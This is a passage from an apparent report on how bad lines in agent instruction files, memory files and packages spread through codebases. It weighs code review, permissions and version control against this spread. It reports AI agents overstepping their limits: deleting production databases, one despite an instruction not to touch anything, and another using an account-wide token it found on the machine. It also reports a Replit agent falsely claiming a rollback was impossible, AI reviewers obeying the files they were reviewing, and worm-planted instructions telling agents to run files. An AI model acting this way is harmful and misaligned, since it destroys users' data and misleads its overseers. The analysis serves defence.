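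A shared file can also make failures happen close together in time, as in the monorepo example, but so can events outside the repository. If a publisher posts the wrong fingerprint for a popular package, the check will fail for every agent that downloads it that morning. A new version of a model can also reach all its users in the same week.

Persistence is probably a more distinctive contribution, because a line in an instruction file outlasts the session in which an agent wrote it. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small projects in which the instruction file called for one convention and all the existing code used another. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file.

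Such lines can survive for a while even in busy projects. Xu and Wu describe one at the software company Supabase that stayed wrong for 13 days, and another in the repository of OpenAI's coding agent that stayed wrong for 24 days. Many files get little attention. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, 2026) found that about 40% of 3,387 sampled instruction files had only one recorded modification.

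A model's bad habit also persists until its developer retrains or replaces the model. A better model removes the habit everywhere at once, but the note the old model wrote is still in the repository. That matters only if the new model follows the note.

### Whether one model's note works on another

Much evidence suggests that content that works on one model often fails on another. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested system prompts tuned for one model on other models, whose accuracy fell by 1.4% on average. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), prompts tuned for one model helped another in 31 of 49 pairings and hurt in 16. Harmful content also transfers unevenly. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which people found 95 attacks that worked on a Qwen model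 but on none of the closed models. The mind viruses that Papadopoulos and colleagues bred also varied greatly in effect between models.

If harmful content must be tailored to a particular model, using several models gives a company some protection, and replacing a model may stop an outbreak. Most of this content was tuned to a model's quirks or designed to overcome its resistance, but the fingerprint note is an ordinary instruction, which developers train all coding agents to follow.

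The results from Xu and Wu fit this. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, followed the outdated file in 86.4% of its choices, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6 Sol, did so in 93.9%. But Codex also rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs. Claude Code never rewrote existing code this way. The same outdated file can therefore influence both models but do much more damage through one of them.

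The conventions in this test were mostly harmless, such as how a program should print its messages. Agents might be more careful with a line about a safety check. The results are weak evidence for this, since Claude Code followed the file in fewer than half of its choices about how to handle money, where a wrong convention can produce wrong sums.

Xu and Wu also found a remedy that worked on both models. They added a sentence to the user's own instruction file telling agents to follow the existing code when it conflicts with the documentation. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and Codex stopped rewriting working code. The added sentence might protect the ferry company against a bad line in AGENTS.md, as long as the code is still sound. But the same instruction could backfire in a repository full of insecure code. Sun and colleagues found that agents copied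 more flaws when told to follow the project's style.

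## Whether code review stops the spread

The sentence that Xu and Wu added helps once a bad line is in the repository. Code review is meant to keep such lines out, but the reviewer at the ferry company accepted the note about the fingerprint check along with forty lines about maps. Several large studies from 2026 give some idea of how often this happens in public projects.

### What a change has to get past

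When the map agent opens its pull request, automated tests usually run first. They can catch code that breaks something, but a new sentence in AGENTS.md won't make them fail. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, point out that no compiler or test suite can check whether such a sentence is true, necessary or safe. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra report that malicious instruction files also often go completely undetected by malware scanners that look for known signatures.

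Tests can still catch some of the consequences. Anthropic runs invariant tests, which check that a security rule still holds after a change, such as a rule that two machines can't exchange network traffic. The ferry company could have a test that rejects any build settings change that leaves the fingerprint check off, even if reviewers approved it. But somebody has to think of the rule beforehand, and leaving that to the agents may not work well. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which the errors of model-written tests clustered tightly, while human errors varied widely.

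An AI reviewer may then comment on the pull request, and a person may approve it. Branch protection, a setting that blocks changes to the main version until they meet certain conditions, can make approval mandatory. Without branch protection, an agent with write access can push a change directly to the main version, and nobody sees the change unless they look for it.

| Safeguard | What it can stop | What it misses |
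|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | changes that break something a test checks | advice in text files, flaws nobody wrote a test for |
| AI review | problems it recognises in a pull request | memory files, local edits, direct pushes |
| Human approval | problems the person notices | memory files, local edits, direct pushes, anything the person skims |
| Branch protection | unapproved changes to the main version | other branches, memory files, accounts that may bypass it |

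Memory files are probably the most important gap in code review. They usually sit outside the shared code, so agents can update them without a pull request. In experiments, Das and colleagues found that these files carried harmful goals far better than ordinary files did. Two agents working in the same folder on a developer's machine can also read each other's edits before anyone commits them. At Anthropic, the automatic reviewer mainly covers infrastructure code, because researchers merge their code into the main codebase less consistently.

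Review also comes after the agent has done its work. By the time anyone reads the map agent's pull request, the agent has already built the program with the check turned off and may have run a tampered file. A reviewer can keep the note from reaching the next agent but can't undo that build.

### One catch and a search

Code review does not need to be perfect. Anthropic argued in April that catching even a low percentage of attempts to undermine its safety research would probably be enough, because staff would then search for similar attempts and deal with most of them. It made a similar argument about agents inserting security holes into code.

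This works well when a bad line spreads by copying. Suppose agents copy the ferry company's note into other files in 50 separate pull requests, and each review has only a 5% chance of catching it. If the reviews are independent, the chance that at least one catches it is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

Someone can then search the repository for "fingerprint check" and find the other copies in minutes. (Whether a 5% catch rate would also stop the copying is a different matter, since that depends on how many new copies each one causes.)

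Review is much less likely to stop a note in a file that every agent loads. The note in the top-level instruction file has to pass review only once to reach 2,000 sessions a day, so the chance of stopping it beforehand is 5% rather than 92%. The 92% figure also assumes that the 50 reviews are independent, which they may not be. If the company's reviewers all regard such notes as normal documentation, the fiftieth is unlikely to object when the first did not.

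For review to stop the spread, catching one copy of a note also has to lead to a search for others. A reviewer might delete the note as clutter and approve the rest of the change without telling anyone. Anthropic says its staff are less likely to investigate rare failures with no clear path to a major incident, and a note about an unreliable check could easily look like such a failure. The company hasn't evaluated how well its follow-up investigations work, and expects them to be less reliable when the evidence is ambiguous. Copies are also harder to find if agents have paraphrased the note or imitated a piece of code. The search may also start late, as with the refusal that sat in a shared notebook for three days.

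Still, a reckless agent usually isn't hiding anything. Anthropic thinks that if Mythos Preview put a security hole into its code, this would most likely be a side effect of working around a technical obstacle. The company has no evidence that the model would do this covertly, or that reviewers would struggle to find and fix the hole later.

### How often anyone looks

Much of the research on this uses AIDev, a dataset of more than 932,000 GitHub pull requests that records which ones came from coding agents. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski et al., 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in repositories with at least 100 stars (GitHub's version of bookmarks). About 61% received no review. Of those that were reviewed, 59% had only AI reviewers, so people took part in reviewing only about 16% of the total.

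But human-written pull requests often go unreviewed too. In repositories with both kinds, people took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human ones. People's comments differed more. About a quarter of their comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on human pull requests.

More recent data show that most merged agent-written pull requests now receive human review, at least in the projects studied. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) draws on over 2.5 million pull requests from 2,860 repositories. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent-written pull requests had received no human review. By February 2026, that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the 14% for human-written ones.

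Over the whole period, in the average project, the author was the only person involved in 40% of agent-written pull requests, compared with 22% of human-written ones. For the ag"agent-written" group, the author was usually the developer who had started the agent. Somebody else took part in about 25% of the agents' pull requests and 48% of the human ones. Agarwal and colleagues note that independent review has either grown or sharply declined, depending on whether the developer who started the agent counts as a second reviewer. For the spread of shortcuts, it seems wrong to count that developer fully as an independent reviewer. The developer may well read the code carefully, but shares the agent's goal of getting the build to pass.

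Newcomers' AI-assisted changes may get even less attention. *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) examined pull requests that people wrote with AI. When the contributor had no previous ownership of code in the project, about 80% were merged without explicit review. When AI wasn't involved, such contributors received more feedback than anyone else.

These are all public projects. Review coverage should be much higher at a company that requires an approval for every merge, as Anthropic does for its shared codebases, but reviewers may still approve changes without reading them carefully.

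### More code, less comment

Agents write code faster than people can read it. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 75% for the AI-generated share of Google's new code, and warnings from Google and Amazon that the volume of AI-generated code can overwhelm reviewers. In the data from Agarwal and colleagues, the median time to merge an agent's pull request rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours in early 2026. The median for human-written pull requests rose from about five hours to eight.

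Adding AI reviewers seems to speed up code review without improving it. Zhong and colleagues studied 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 projects, before and after the projects adopted AI reviewers. In many projects, decisions came faster when an AI agent started the review or several took part. But most combinations of human and AI reviewers had more warning signs than human review alone, such as very large changes or one reviewer handling at least half of an author's work. These signs describe the review process, and the study didn't count the defects that got through.

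People may also become less careful as they review more agent-written code. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests. The approval rate rose from 28% in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 42% in the latest tenth, while the average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The median wait for a review grew from 3.9 hours in the first half of each reviewer's record to 13.5 hours in the second. Over roughly the same months, the approval rate for human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell.

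Yu and colleagues think reviewers under a growing workload were approving by habit, though they can't rule out that the agents' code improved and deserved more approvals. Their result and the rise in review coverage that Agarwal and colleagues found could both be right, since reviewers may be looking at more pull requests but less carefully at each one. A quick look would be enough to catch an obviously broken change, but probably not one odd line in an otherwise good change.

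### The instruction file in a larger change

Yang and colleagues collected 2,870 pull requests that changed instruction files, the files that matter most for codebase-mediated spread, from 2,246 repositories with more than 100 stars. In about 72% of the pull requests, no reviewer raised a substantive point about the instruction file.

The ferry company's mistake is common. In 69% of the pull requests, the instruction file came with other changes, typically to four other files. In a third of all the pull requests, reviewers commented on something else but not on the instruction file. In two thirds, the changes to the instruction file were all additions, so reviewers had no earlier wording to compare them with. The true rate of neglect may be higher, because the sample excluded direct pushes and pull requests with no comments from anyone but the author.

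AI reviewers mostly commented on formatting, inconsistencies and broken references, while people more often asked whether something was missing or untrue. Almost all the comments that questioned whether a rule should exist came from people. An AI reviewer might therefore approve "Fingerprint check is unreliable. Build with it off.", which is well formatted and refers to a real setting, but may be false and shouldn't be a rule even if it's true.

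To see whether AI reviewers could do better, Yang and colleagues gave three of them the full repositories for 446 of these pull requests. People had raised 1,912 valid concerns in those pull requests. Codex raised 1.3% of them, Claude Code 3.2% and OpenCode 3.9%. Together they raised 6.9%. No AI reviewer raised more than one of the 38 security concerns.

The 96% miss rate covers every concern that human reviewers raised, not only those about dangerous instructions. About a third were requests for missing content, and failing to make the same request isn't a safety failure. The researchers also used each product's standard code review, with no special attention to instruction files, and a third of Codex's reviews were very short dismissals. Codex ran on GPT-5.5 and Claude Code on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and both models now have successors. But the gap between human and AI reviewers is so large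 that these limitations probably don't explain all of it.

They observed several cases in which the AI reviewer loaded the changed instruction file as guidance for itself and obeyed the rules it was supposed to judge. In those cases, the bad line had spread to the reviewer too. A company could reduce this problem by making the reviewer load the old version of the file and treat the new one only as text to examine.

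### What reviewers find in ordinary code

AI reviewers do much better on code. Yang and colleagues cite one benchmark in which single tools found 20% to 32% of known problems and four tools together found 41.5%. On another, the best tool scored 73% to 77%. The difference between the benchmarks suggests that results depend heavily on what counts as a problem.

AI reviewers also raise false alarms. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that more detailed prompts can lead a model to report errors in correct code. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) examined 98 pull requests that only AI had reviewed and that projects then closed without merging. In 60% of them, at most 30% of the AI's comments were useful. A developer who gets many useless warnings will probably start to skip them, including the occasional useful one.

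None of these studies planted errors and counted how many of them human reviewers found, so there is no equally clear figure for people. Older research on human review, summarised by Yang and colleagues, found that about 75% of comments concerned maintainability, such as naming and structure, rather than functional defects. Some harmful content will get past both human and AI reviewers, particularly if its author intended it to.

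### Two reviewers with the same blind spots

Adding a second reviewer helps only as far as the two miss different things. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 20% of bad lines. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If they always miss the same lines, both miss 20%, and the second reviewer adds nothing. In general, with a miss rate *m* and a correlation *ρ* between the misses, the share that gets past both is

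*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*).

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of bad lines. Out of 1,000 bad lines, 40 would get past both reviewers if their misses were independent, 120 if their misses had a correlation of 0.5, and 200 if they missed the same lines.

How similar the reviewer is to the author can matter even more. A reviewer that misses 20% of bad lines in general might miss most of those that its own model tends to write, because a shortcut that seemed reasonable to the author could seem reasonable to the reviewer for the same reason. Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used one model to grade others on multiple-choice questions. The grader marked wrong answers as right when it would have made the same mistake, which made weaker models look better than they were, especially those from the grader's own company. In April, Anthropic's automatic reviewer ran on Claude Opus 4.6, while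 Mythos Preview, a different Anthropic model, was doing much of the coding.

Agents often review work from their own product. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.83 million agent-written pull requests and found AI reviews on 248,641 of them, or 8.8%. In about 84% of those cases, the same product wrote and reviewed the code. For GitHub's Copilot the share was 96%, whereas other products reviewed nearly all of the Claude Code and Cursor pull requests that received AI reviews. However, one product can offer several models and two products can run the same one, so these figures are only weak evidence of how often author and reviewer share a model.

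*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song 2026) tested whether mixing models improves review. Claude Opus 4.6 had produced 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts, which contained 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But this was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A small model from a third company was no better than the original. Because the errors were planted, the test also can't show whether a model overlooks the mistakes it makes naturally, which is the more worrying case here.

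In an experiment by Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, the reviewer's ability mattered at least as much as whether it was a different model from the one that wrote the code. They gave Codex and Claude 116 programming problems and let a reviewer rewrite each solution without running it. Codex solved 83 problems alone, 98 after reviewing its own work and 104 after Claude reviewed it. Claude solved 106 alone and 106 after reviewing its own work, because it fixed three solutions and broke three others. When Codex reviewed Claude's work, the number of solved problems fell to 96.

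Review can still help when the same model wrote the code. Codex improved a good deal when it checked its own work, and the agents that Sun and colleagues tested usually found their own security bugs when they reviewed their code. Starting the review in a fresh session helps, because Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models judge code more leniently when it appears as their own earlier output.

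### Where human attention is worth most

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that companies should stop requiring people to review agents' code. The paper claims that mandatory human review doesn't give meaningful assurance or keep up with the volume of code, and that agents can meet every goal of code review more cheaply. The evidence of hurried approvals gives the argument some support, and it may prove right for ordinary code as AI reviewers improve.

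Code review is much weaker for instruction files, where AI reviewers missed nearly everything that human reviewers raised. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra recommend that organisations define which agent-facing files they permit and ideally require an automated review before merging them. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that a standard AI reviewer wouldn't be enough. They propose a specialised reviewer that fixes simple errors itself and asks a maintainer about anything that depends on judgment, such as whether a rule should exist.

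A company could also require a separate pull request for changes to its top-level instruction file, approved by a person other than the agent's operator. The ferry company's reviewer would then have had one line to read instead of forty-one. This would add little work because so few files reach every agent, but it would not address memory files or insecure code that agents imitate.

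## Whether repository boundaries and permissions contain it

A company can also assume that some bad lines will get past review, and limit how far each one spreads. Suppose the ferry company splits its monorepo into separate repositories for maps, bookings and payroll. The note about the fingerprint check is now in a file that the payroll agent never loads, so a careless approval does only local damage. How well this works depends on what still connects the repositories.

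### What still crosses between repositories

An agent usually accesses a repository with a token. The company can issue a token that works for only one repository, so that the map agent can't write its note into payroll's files. The company can also give an agent read-only access to a repository. This protects the repository from changes, but the agent may still pick up bad advice there and apply it in its own project.

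Separate repositories don't stop people from copying a useful-looking instruction file from one to another, or the payroll team from installing a package that the maps team publishes. An agent that works on maps on Monday and payroll on Tuesday with the same memory file can also carry the note across, even if it never has access to both repositories at once. A separate memory for each repository would prevent this, but the agent would have to relearn things it already knew.

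Restricting a token to one repository also protects less if that repository contains other keys. Socket's *New GhostAction Wave Hits Hundreds of Repos* (2026) describes a campaign that searched projects' code and history for cloud and AI credentials. An agent that finds such a key during ordinary work could also use it, as Claude Mythos 5 used leaked credentials in its cybersecurity test.

### Sandboxes and network rules

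A sandbox keeps an agent away from the other files and programs on its machine. But the agent's commit has to leave the sandbox, and any careless note in the commit leaves with it. So a sandbox does very little to stop codebase-mediated spread, although it does a lot to stop an agent from damaging a computer or finding a developer's saved passwords. Anything that several sandboxes share can also connect them, as the package store did at OpenAI.

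Network rules limit which addresses an agent can contact, and could have kept the agents in several of the 2026 incidents away from outside companies' systems. But most coding agents need a package registry and a service such as GitHub, and both can carry messages as well as code. A rule that allows only a company's own repositories is much stricter than one that allows all of GitHub, where UK AISI's agents left messages for each other.

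### Five repositories in 49 seconds

Several worms in 2026 moved directly between repositories, so they are a useful test of these limits. In June, a worm called Miasma put a malicious commit into mantine-datatable, a tool for showing tables on web pages, and into four other repositories of the same maintainer. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* found that all five commits arrived within 49 seconds, which suggests a script using one stolen token. Keeping the projects in separate repositories didn't stop the worm, probably because the same token could write to all five.

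The commit changed the project's settings so that opening it in Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI or VS Code could run the worm without any decision by a model. For Cursor, another coding tool, the worm left an instruction telling the agent to run a file as part of the project's setup. That instruction is fairly close to the ferry company's note, except that somebody wrote it to do harm. SafeDep gives no figure for how often agents followed it. Choosing a less common tool may not give much protection, since Dataminr reports that published code, said to be Miasma's, targets 15 coding tools.

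Many coding tools ask whether the developer trusts a folder before they run commands from it. According to SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code*, they usually ask only once, and developers click through without reading the question. A developer who said yes in March may get no new warning when a worm changes the project in June. Reading the question carefully wouldn't help the ferry company much, because its developers do trust their own project. When an agent works unattended, nobody is there to answer the question.

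SafeDep first listed 123 affected repositories in dozens of accounts. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm* reports that a second scan, on 11 June, found 86 of them still infected and 37 newly found ones, for a total of 123 again, across 56 accounts. These are minimum figures, because GitHub's code search covers only part of what it hosts. Most owners that had cleaned up had a security team. Some others had cleaned only the main branch, while the worm remained on other branches that the same token could reach.

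The maintainer of mantine-datatable replaced tokens and rebuilt two laptops in May, but a token from January still worked in June because the maintainer had never revoked the authorisation behind it. If tokens had expired after a day, it would not have worked.

SafeDep thinks the attackers most likely got the token through a compromised package. If so, the worm reached this maintainer through the registry and then moved between repositories. It is much less clear how often the worm passed from one owner to another through a repository alone.

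### The 73 Microsoft repositories

Miasma also affected Microsoft, though less than the headlines suggested. Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* (2026) states that the worm compromised 73 of the company's repositories. The number comes from OpenSourceMalware's *Miasma Blight Reaches Microsoft*, which counted the repositories GitHub disabled within 105 seconds on 5 June and called the connection to Miasma circumstantial.

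*Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (Kurmi, 2026) describes a malicious commit in Azure/durabletask, one of the 73 repositories GitHub disabled. The attacker used a contributor's account that had already been involved in a May attack on the related Python package. SafeDep's list of infected repositories includes Azure/durabletask and one other Microsoft repository, and these are the only two of the 73 with public evidence of infection. Microsoft told Expert Insights that it had temporarily removed some repositories while it investigated, and had restored them all after review.

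Disabling the repositories to contain the infection also caused a correlated failure at other companies. One of the repositories, functions-action, contains a step that other companies' automated systems fetch from GitHub when they release software. Those releases stopped working, as builds had when left-pad disappeared from npm. OpenSourceMalware advises companies to pin such a step to one exact commit, but concedes that a pinned step would have failed too, only more predictably. A company that cuts off access to widely used code has to weigh this disruption against the chance that the code is infected.

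### How far one owner's access reaches

A worm called testmetest took control of 42 repositories belonging to 11 owners. The number of owners comes from dasTECHNO's *npm-Wurm testmetest* (2026), a German report on an analysis that the security company JFrog published in October. JFrog gives the same number of repositories in its own summary. The attackers had been hijacking accounts since July, and in late September a script altered many of the repositories together. When researchers first noticed the campaign in October, it looked like a trial run without real victims.

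Similar counts exist for two other campaigns. JFrog's *IronWorm* (2026) describes a worm that used stolen credentials to commit itself to its victims' repositories, and SC Media counted 57 projects in nine organisations. In May, the Megalodon campaign targeted 5,561 repositories associated with 978 usernames, according to The Hacker News (2026).

| Campaign | Repositories | Owners | Repositories per owner |
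|---|---|---|---|
| Miasma, still infected on 11 June | 123 | 56 | 2.2 |
| testmetest | 42 | 11 | 3.8 |
| Megalodon | 5,561 | 978 | 5.7 |
| IronWorm | 57 | 9 | 6.3 |

These averages are fairly encouraging. A stolen credential typically opened a handful of repositories, and the attackers needed another credential to go further. In Megalodon, about a third of the usernames matched computers that already had password-stealing malware on them, so many of those accounts seem to have been compromised separately rather than through spread from one infected repository to the next.

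But the averages are probably low because many of the victims were individuals and small teams, who have few repositories. An employee of a large company can have access to far more. In May 2026, attackers got into one GitHub employee's computer and copied roughly 3,800 of the company's internal repositories, according to Sophos. That is about 17 times the combined total for Miasma, testmetest and IronWorm in the table. The attackers only copied the code, and companies often let employees read much more than they can change. Still, dividing code into separate repositories does little to stop someone whose credentials open all of them.

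Aikido's *wfx-loot campaign pushes CI secret stealer to tens of thousands of repositories* describes what may be the year's largest campaign by number of repositories. Compromised accounts pushed the malicious code there too. Narrower permissions would have helped a great deal if a few accounts with very wide access pushed it, but much less if thousands of ordinary accounts did.

### One maintenance agent

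A worm writes to every repository it can reach, whereas a careless agent usually writes only to the repositories its task involves. The counts from the worms are therefore a guide to how many repositories a bad line could reach through a credential. A careless agent would normally spread it to fewer, unless its task involved all the repositories it could reach.

Suppose the ferry company has grown to 100 repositories, each with its own agent that can't write anywhere else. A bad line in one repository stays there. The company then adds a maintenance agent to keep all 100 instruction files consistent. This agent will read a bad line wherever it starts and can copy it to the other 99 repositories, even though the average agent can still write to only about two.

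If the maintenance agent has a one-in-ten chance of treating the line as company practice, the line leads to about ten copies on average, because it leads to 99 when the agent treats it that way and none otherwise. Counting how many agents have narrow permissions would miss this risk almost entirely. The company would do better to look for the few agents that both read from and write to many repositories, and to split those two jobs where it can.

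### Pinned versions and waiting periods

Packages cross repository boundaries by design, so they need their own limits. A lock file keeps new releases out, and exact pins do the same for direct dependencies, but neither helps if the chosen version is already bad. An agent with permission to update dependencies can also change the pin or regenerate the lock file, perhaps just to make a failing test pass.

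A waiting period holds back new versions even when someone asks for the latest one. OX Security recommends installing only packages that are more than 24 hours old. That would have kept out the malicious versions of chalk and debug, which were available for about two hours. The wait relies on other people or automated scanners to find the problem in the meantime. It also delays urgent security fixes, unless the company makes exceptions for them.

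Waiting would protect much less against a careless release like the ferry company's version 2.4.1, which would still look harmless after a day. If a release crashed programs, though, the first users would complain and everyone still waiting would avoid it.

Pinning package versions and delaying updates do not stop infected files that reach a repository by a route other than packages. The published packages of the maintainer hit by Miasma were clean, but a developer who pinned every version and waited a week could still have opened an infected copy of the source code. ChainDrop spread through both source code and packages.

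### As agents get more access

An agent on a developer's computer often runs with the developer's access, which can be much wider than its task requires. The Hacker News' *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations* (2026) reports that the Shai-Hulud worm now looks for credentials in 469 places, including cloud and AI tool settings. No single machine will have credentials in all of them, but a token limited to one repository is a weak boundary if the agent can read a dozen other credentials from the same disk. A sandbox helps most here because it can hide those other credentials from the agent.

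Agents' own credentials have also become a target. JFrog analysed a hijacked release of agent-framework, Microsoft's package for building agents, and found that it collected cloud identities and AI developers' secrets every time Python started. A thief with an agent's credentials can do whatever the agent was allowed to do, so wide permissions increase the harm from an attack as well as from the agent's own mistakes.

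There are good reasons to give agents more access anyway. If a function appears in 30 repositories, an agent that can edit all 30 will rename it faster and more consistently than 30 agents that can each edit one. Shared memory saves agents from solving the same problem repeatedly. But wider access and shared memory each remove a boundary, and boundaries seem to matter, since the mind viruses that Papadopoulos and colleagues bred spread much less in the separate layout than in the connected one.

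The ferry company could keep some of the protection by giving an agent a new token for each task, set to expire when the task ends. This seems worth the trouble, because the worms hit both the mantine-datatable maintainer and Microsoft through access that attackers had probably gained weeks earlier. But expiry wouldn't remove a bad line the agent had already written.

The company could also let its maintenance agent propose changes to every repository but not merge them. Each repository's team would then decide whether to accept the line about the fingerprint check. One attentive team might catch it and warn the others. But 99 teams would receive nearly identical pull requests from an agent that is usually right, and many would probably approve them without much thought.

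## What version control can and cannot undo

If the ferry company's note gets past review and no permission stops it from spreading, the company can still go back to an earlier version. Git, the version control system that GitHub is built around, keeps every committed version of every file, so an agent that edits or deletes a file in the ordinary way doesn't destroy the earlier versions. This protects the files very well but does much less to undo what agents did because of them.

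### Reverting a change

A developer first has to find the commit that caused the problem. Git can show which commit last changed each line of a file, so anyone who spots the fingerprint note can see within seconds when it arrived and under whose account. Finding the commit is harder when the only clue is a symptom. If a program worked 1,000 commits ago and fails today, the developer can test the commit in the middle, rule out the half that can't contain the fault, and repeat. About ten tests are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. But this method needs a test that can tell good versions from bad ones, and the existing tests can't do that for the fingerprint check, because a build with the check off passes all of them.

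The developer can then revert the commit. Git makes a new commit that removes the lines the old one added and puts back the lines it removed. The old commit stays in the history. In the ferry company's case, reverting the map agent's commit would also remove the map update, so the developer would probably delete just the one bad line.

Later work can complicate reverting a commit. If someone has since edited the same lines, Git reports a conflict, and a person or an agent has to decide what the text should be. If later code relies on the change without touching the same lines, Git reverts the commit without reporting a conflict, and the program may break.

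Finally, the company has to rebuild and release the program, since copies already running don't change when the repository does. For a recent, isolated change, the whole process may take only minutes.

### Forty commits later

Suppose the note was in the top-level instruction file for two weeks before a developer noticed it. Agents made 300 commits in that time, and the note influenced 40 of them. Deleting the note stops new sessions from picking it up from that file, but it doesn't change the 40 commits.

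| What the commits did | Number | What the company still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Switched the check off in another folder's build settings | 21 | switch it back on in each folder |
| Copied the note into another instruction file | 8 | find and delete the copies |
| Made ordinary changes that an agent built and tested with the check off | 7 | check the packages those builds used and rebuild |
| Replaced a publisher's fingerprint with that of the file that arrived | 4 | get the correct fingerprints from the publishers |

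Git can't undo these commits along with the note because it records what changed and in what order, but not why. Checking which agents loaded the file doesn't help either, since all of them did.

The company could restore the repository to its state before the note, but it would lose 260 good commits along with the 40 bad ones. Otherwise, it has to find the 40. A search for the build setting finds 21 of them, and a search for the note's wording finds the exact copies. The seven ordinary changes contain no trace of the problem, so the company could identify them only from records of the agents' sessions, if it kept any. The four false fingerprints are probably the most dangerous, because once the check is back on, it will compare each of those packages with the wrong fingerprint and let it through.

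The note could also come back. An agent whose job is to keep instruction files consistent might see the note in eight files but not in a ninth, and restore it there.

### What the history doesn't contain

A repository usually holds the code that reads and writes a database, but not the records in the database. If an agent deletes the records, reverting the code does not restore them. Backups are normally outside the repository too, and an agent with wide enough permissions can also delete those. Agents' memory files are often stored elsewhere, so an agent may continue a practice it saved there even after someone removes that practice from AGENTS.md.

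If an agent commits a password or access token by mistake, a revert removes it from the current files but leaves it in the history, where anyone with access can read it. The company can rewrite the history, but somebody may already have a copy, so the reliable remedy is to revoke the credential. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, records that OpenAI started revoking affected credentials on 19 July. The next day it asked Hugging Face for help revoking Hugging Face's credentials and learned that the company had already revoked them.

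Reverting a change also doesn't fix copies of the code held elsewhere. Other people may have forked the repository (made their own copy of it), and package mirrors and caches may hold old releases. Registries withdrew the worst packages of 2025 and 2026 within hours, but that didn't remove them from the machines that had installed them. If the ferry company publishes a corrected version of its timetable app, passengers still have to install it.

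Version control cannot undo a payment or a message that someone has already read. If a faulty change makes a ferry company refund 500 tickets by mistake, reverting the change prevents further refunds, but the company still has to ask the 500 passengers to return the money.

### What agents have deleted

Agents have destroyed data in several documented cases. These cases involved single agents rather than spread through a codebase, but they give some idea of what companies can recover.

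In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building a web app with an agent from Replit, a software development platform. He had told the agent not to touch anything, but it deleted a database of executive contacts, according to a report quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The agent then told him that a rollback would be impossible. Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried one anyway and got the data back. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covered database changes. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive later announced an automatic separation between development databases and production databases, which real users depend on.

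The best-documented case is probably that of Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who runs an online course platform. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, which Grigorev wrote as alexeyondata, describes 26 and 27 February 2026 almost hour by hour. Claude Code was using Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure and records what it manages in a state file. Grigorev had moved to a new computer without that file, so Terraform began building everything a second time. Grigorev stopped it and asked the agent to delete the duplicates.

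Grigorev then copied over an archive from the old computer. The agent unpacked it, replaced the current state file with the old one, and told Terraform to destroy everything it managed, which now included the real course platform. Claude had earlier advised keeping the two projects separate, but Grigorev combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

The platform's database held two and a half years of students' work, including one table with more than 1.9 million rows. Its automatic backups disappeared with it. Grigorev could recreate the servers and network fairly quickly with Terraform, but not the students' work. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, found a backup that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion.

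Two months later, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in a test environment for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. It encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that the deletion took about nine seconds and removed the production database and the backups stored with it.

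The volume was hosted by a company called Railway. Abdelwahab gives Railway's version of events in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had found a token on the user's machine that gave access to the whole account. Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo such a deletion, but the agent sent its request directly to Railway's programming interface, where deletion was immediate.

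Railway initially indicated that it couldn't recover the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* describes how PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding newer bookings from payment histories and calendar entries. Meanwhile, people were arriving to collect cars, and the system had no record of their bookings. Railway restored the data from disaster backups it kept elsewhere, within 30 minutes of PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, reaching its chief executive.

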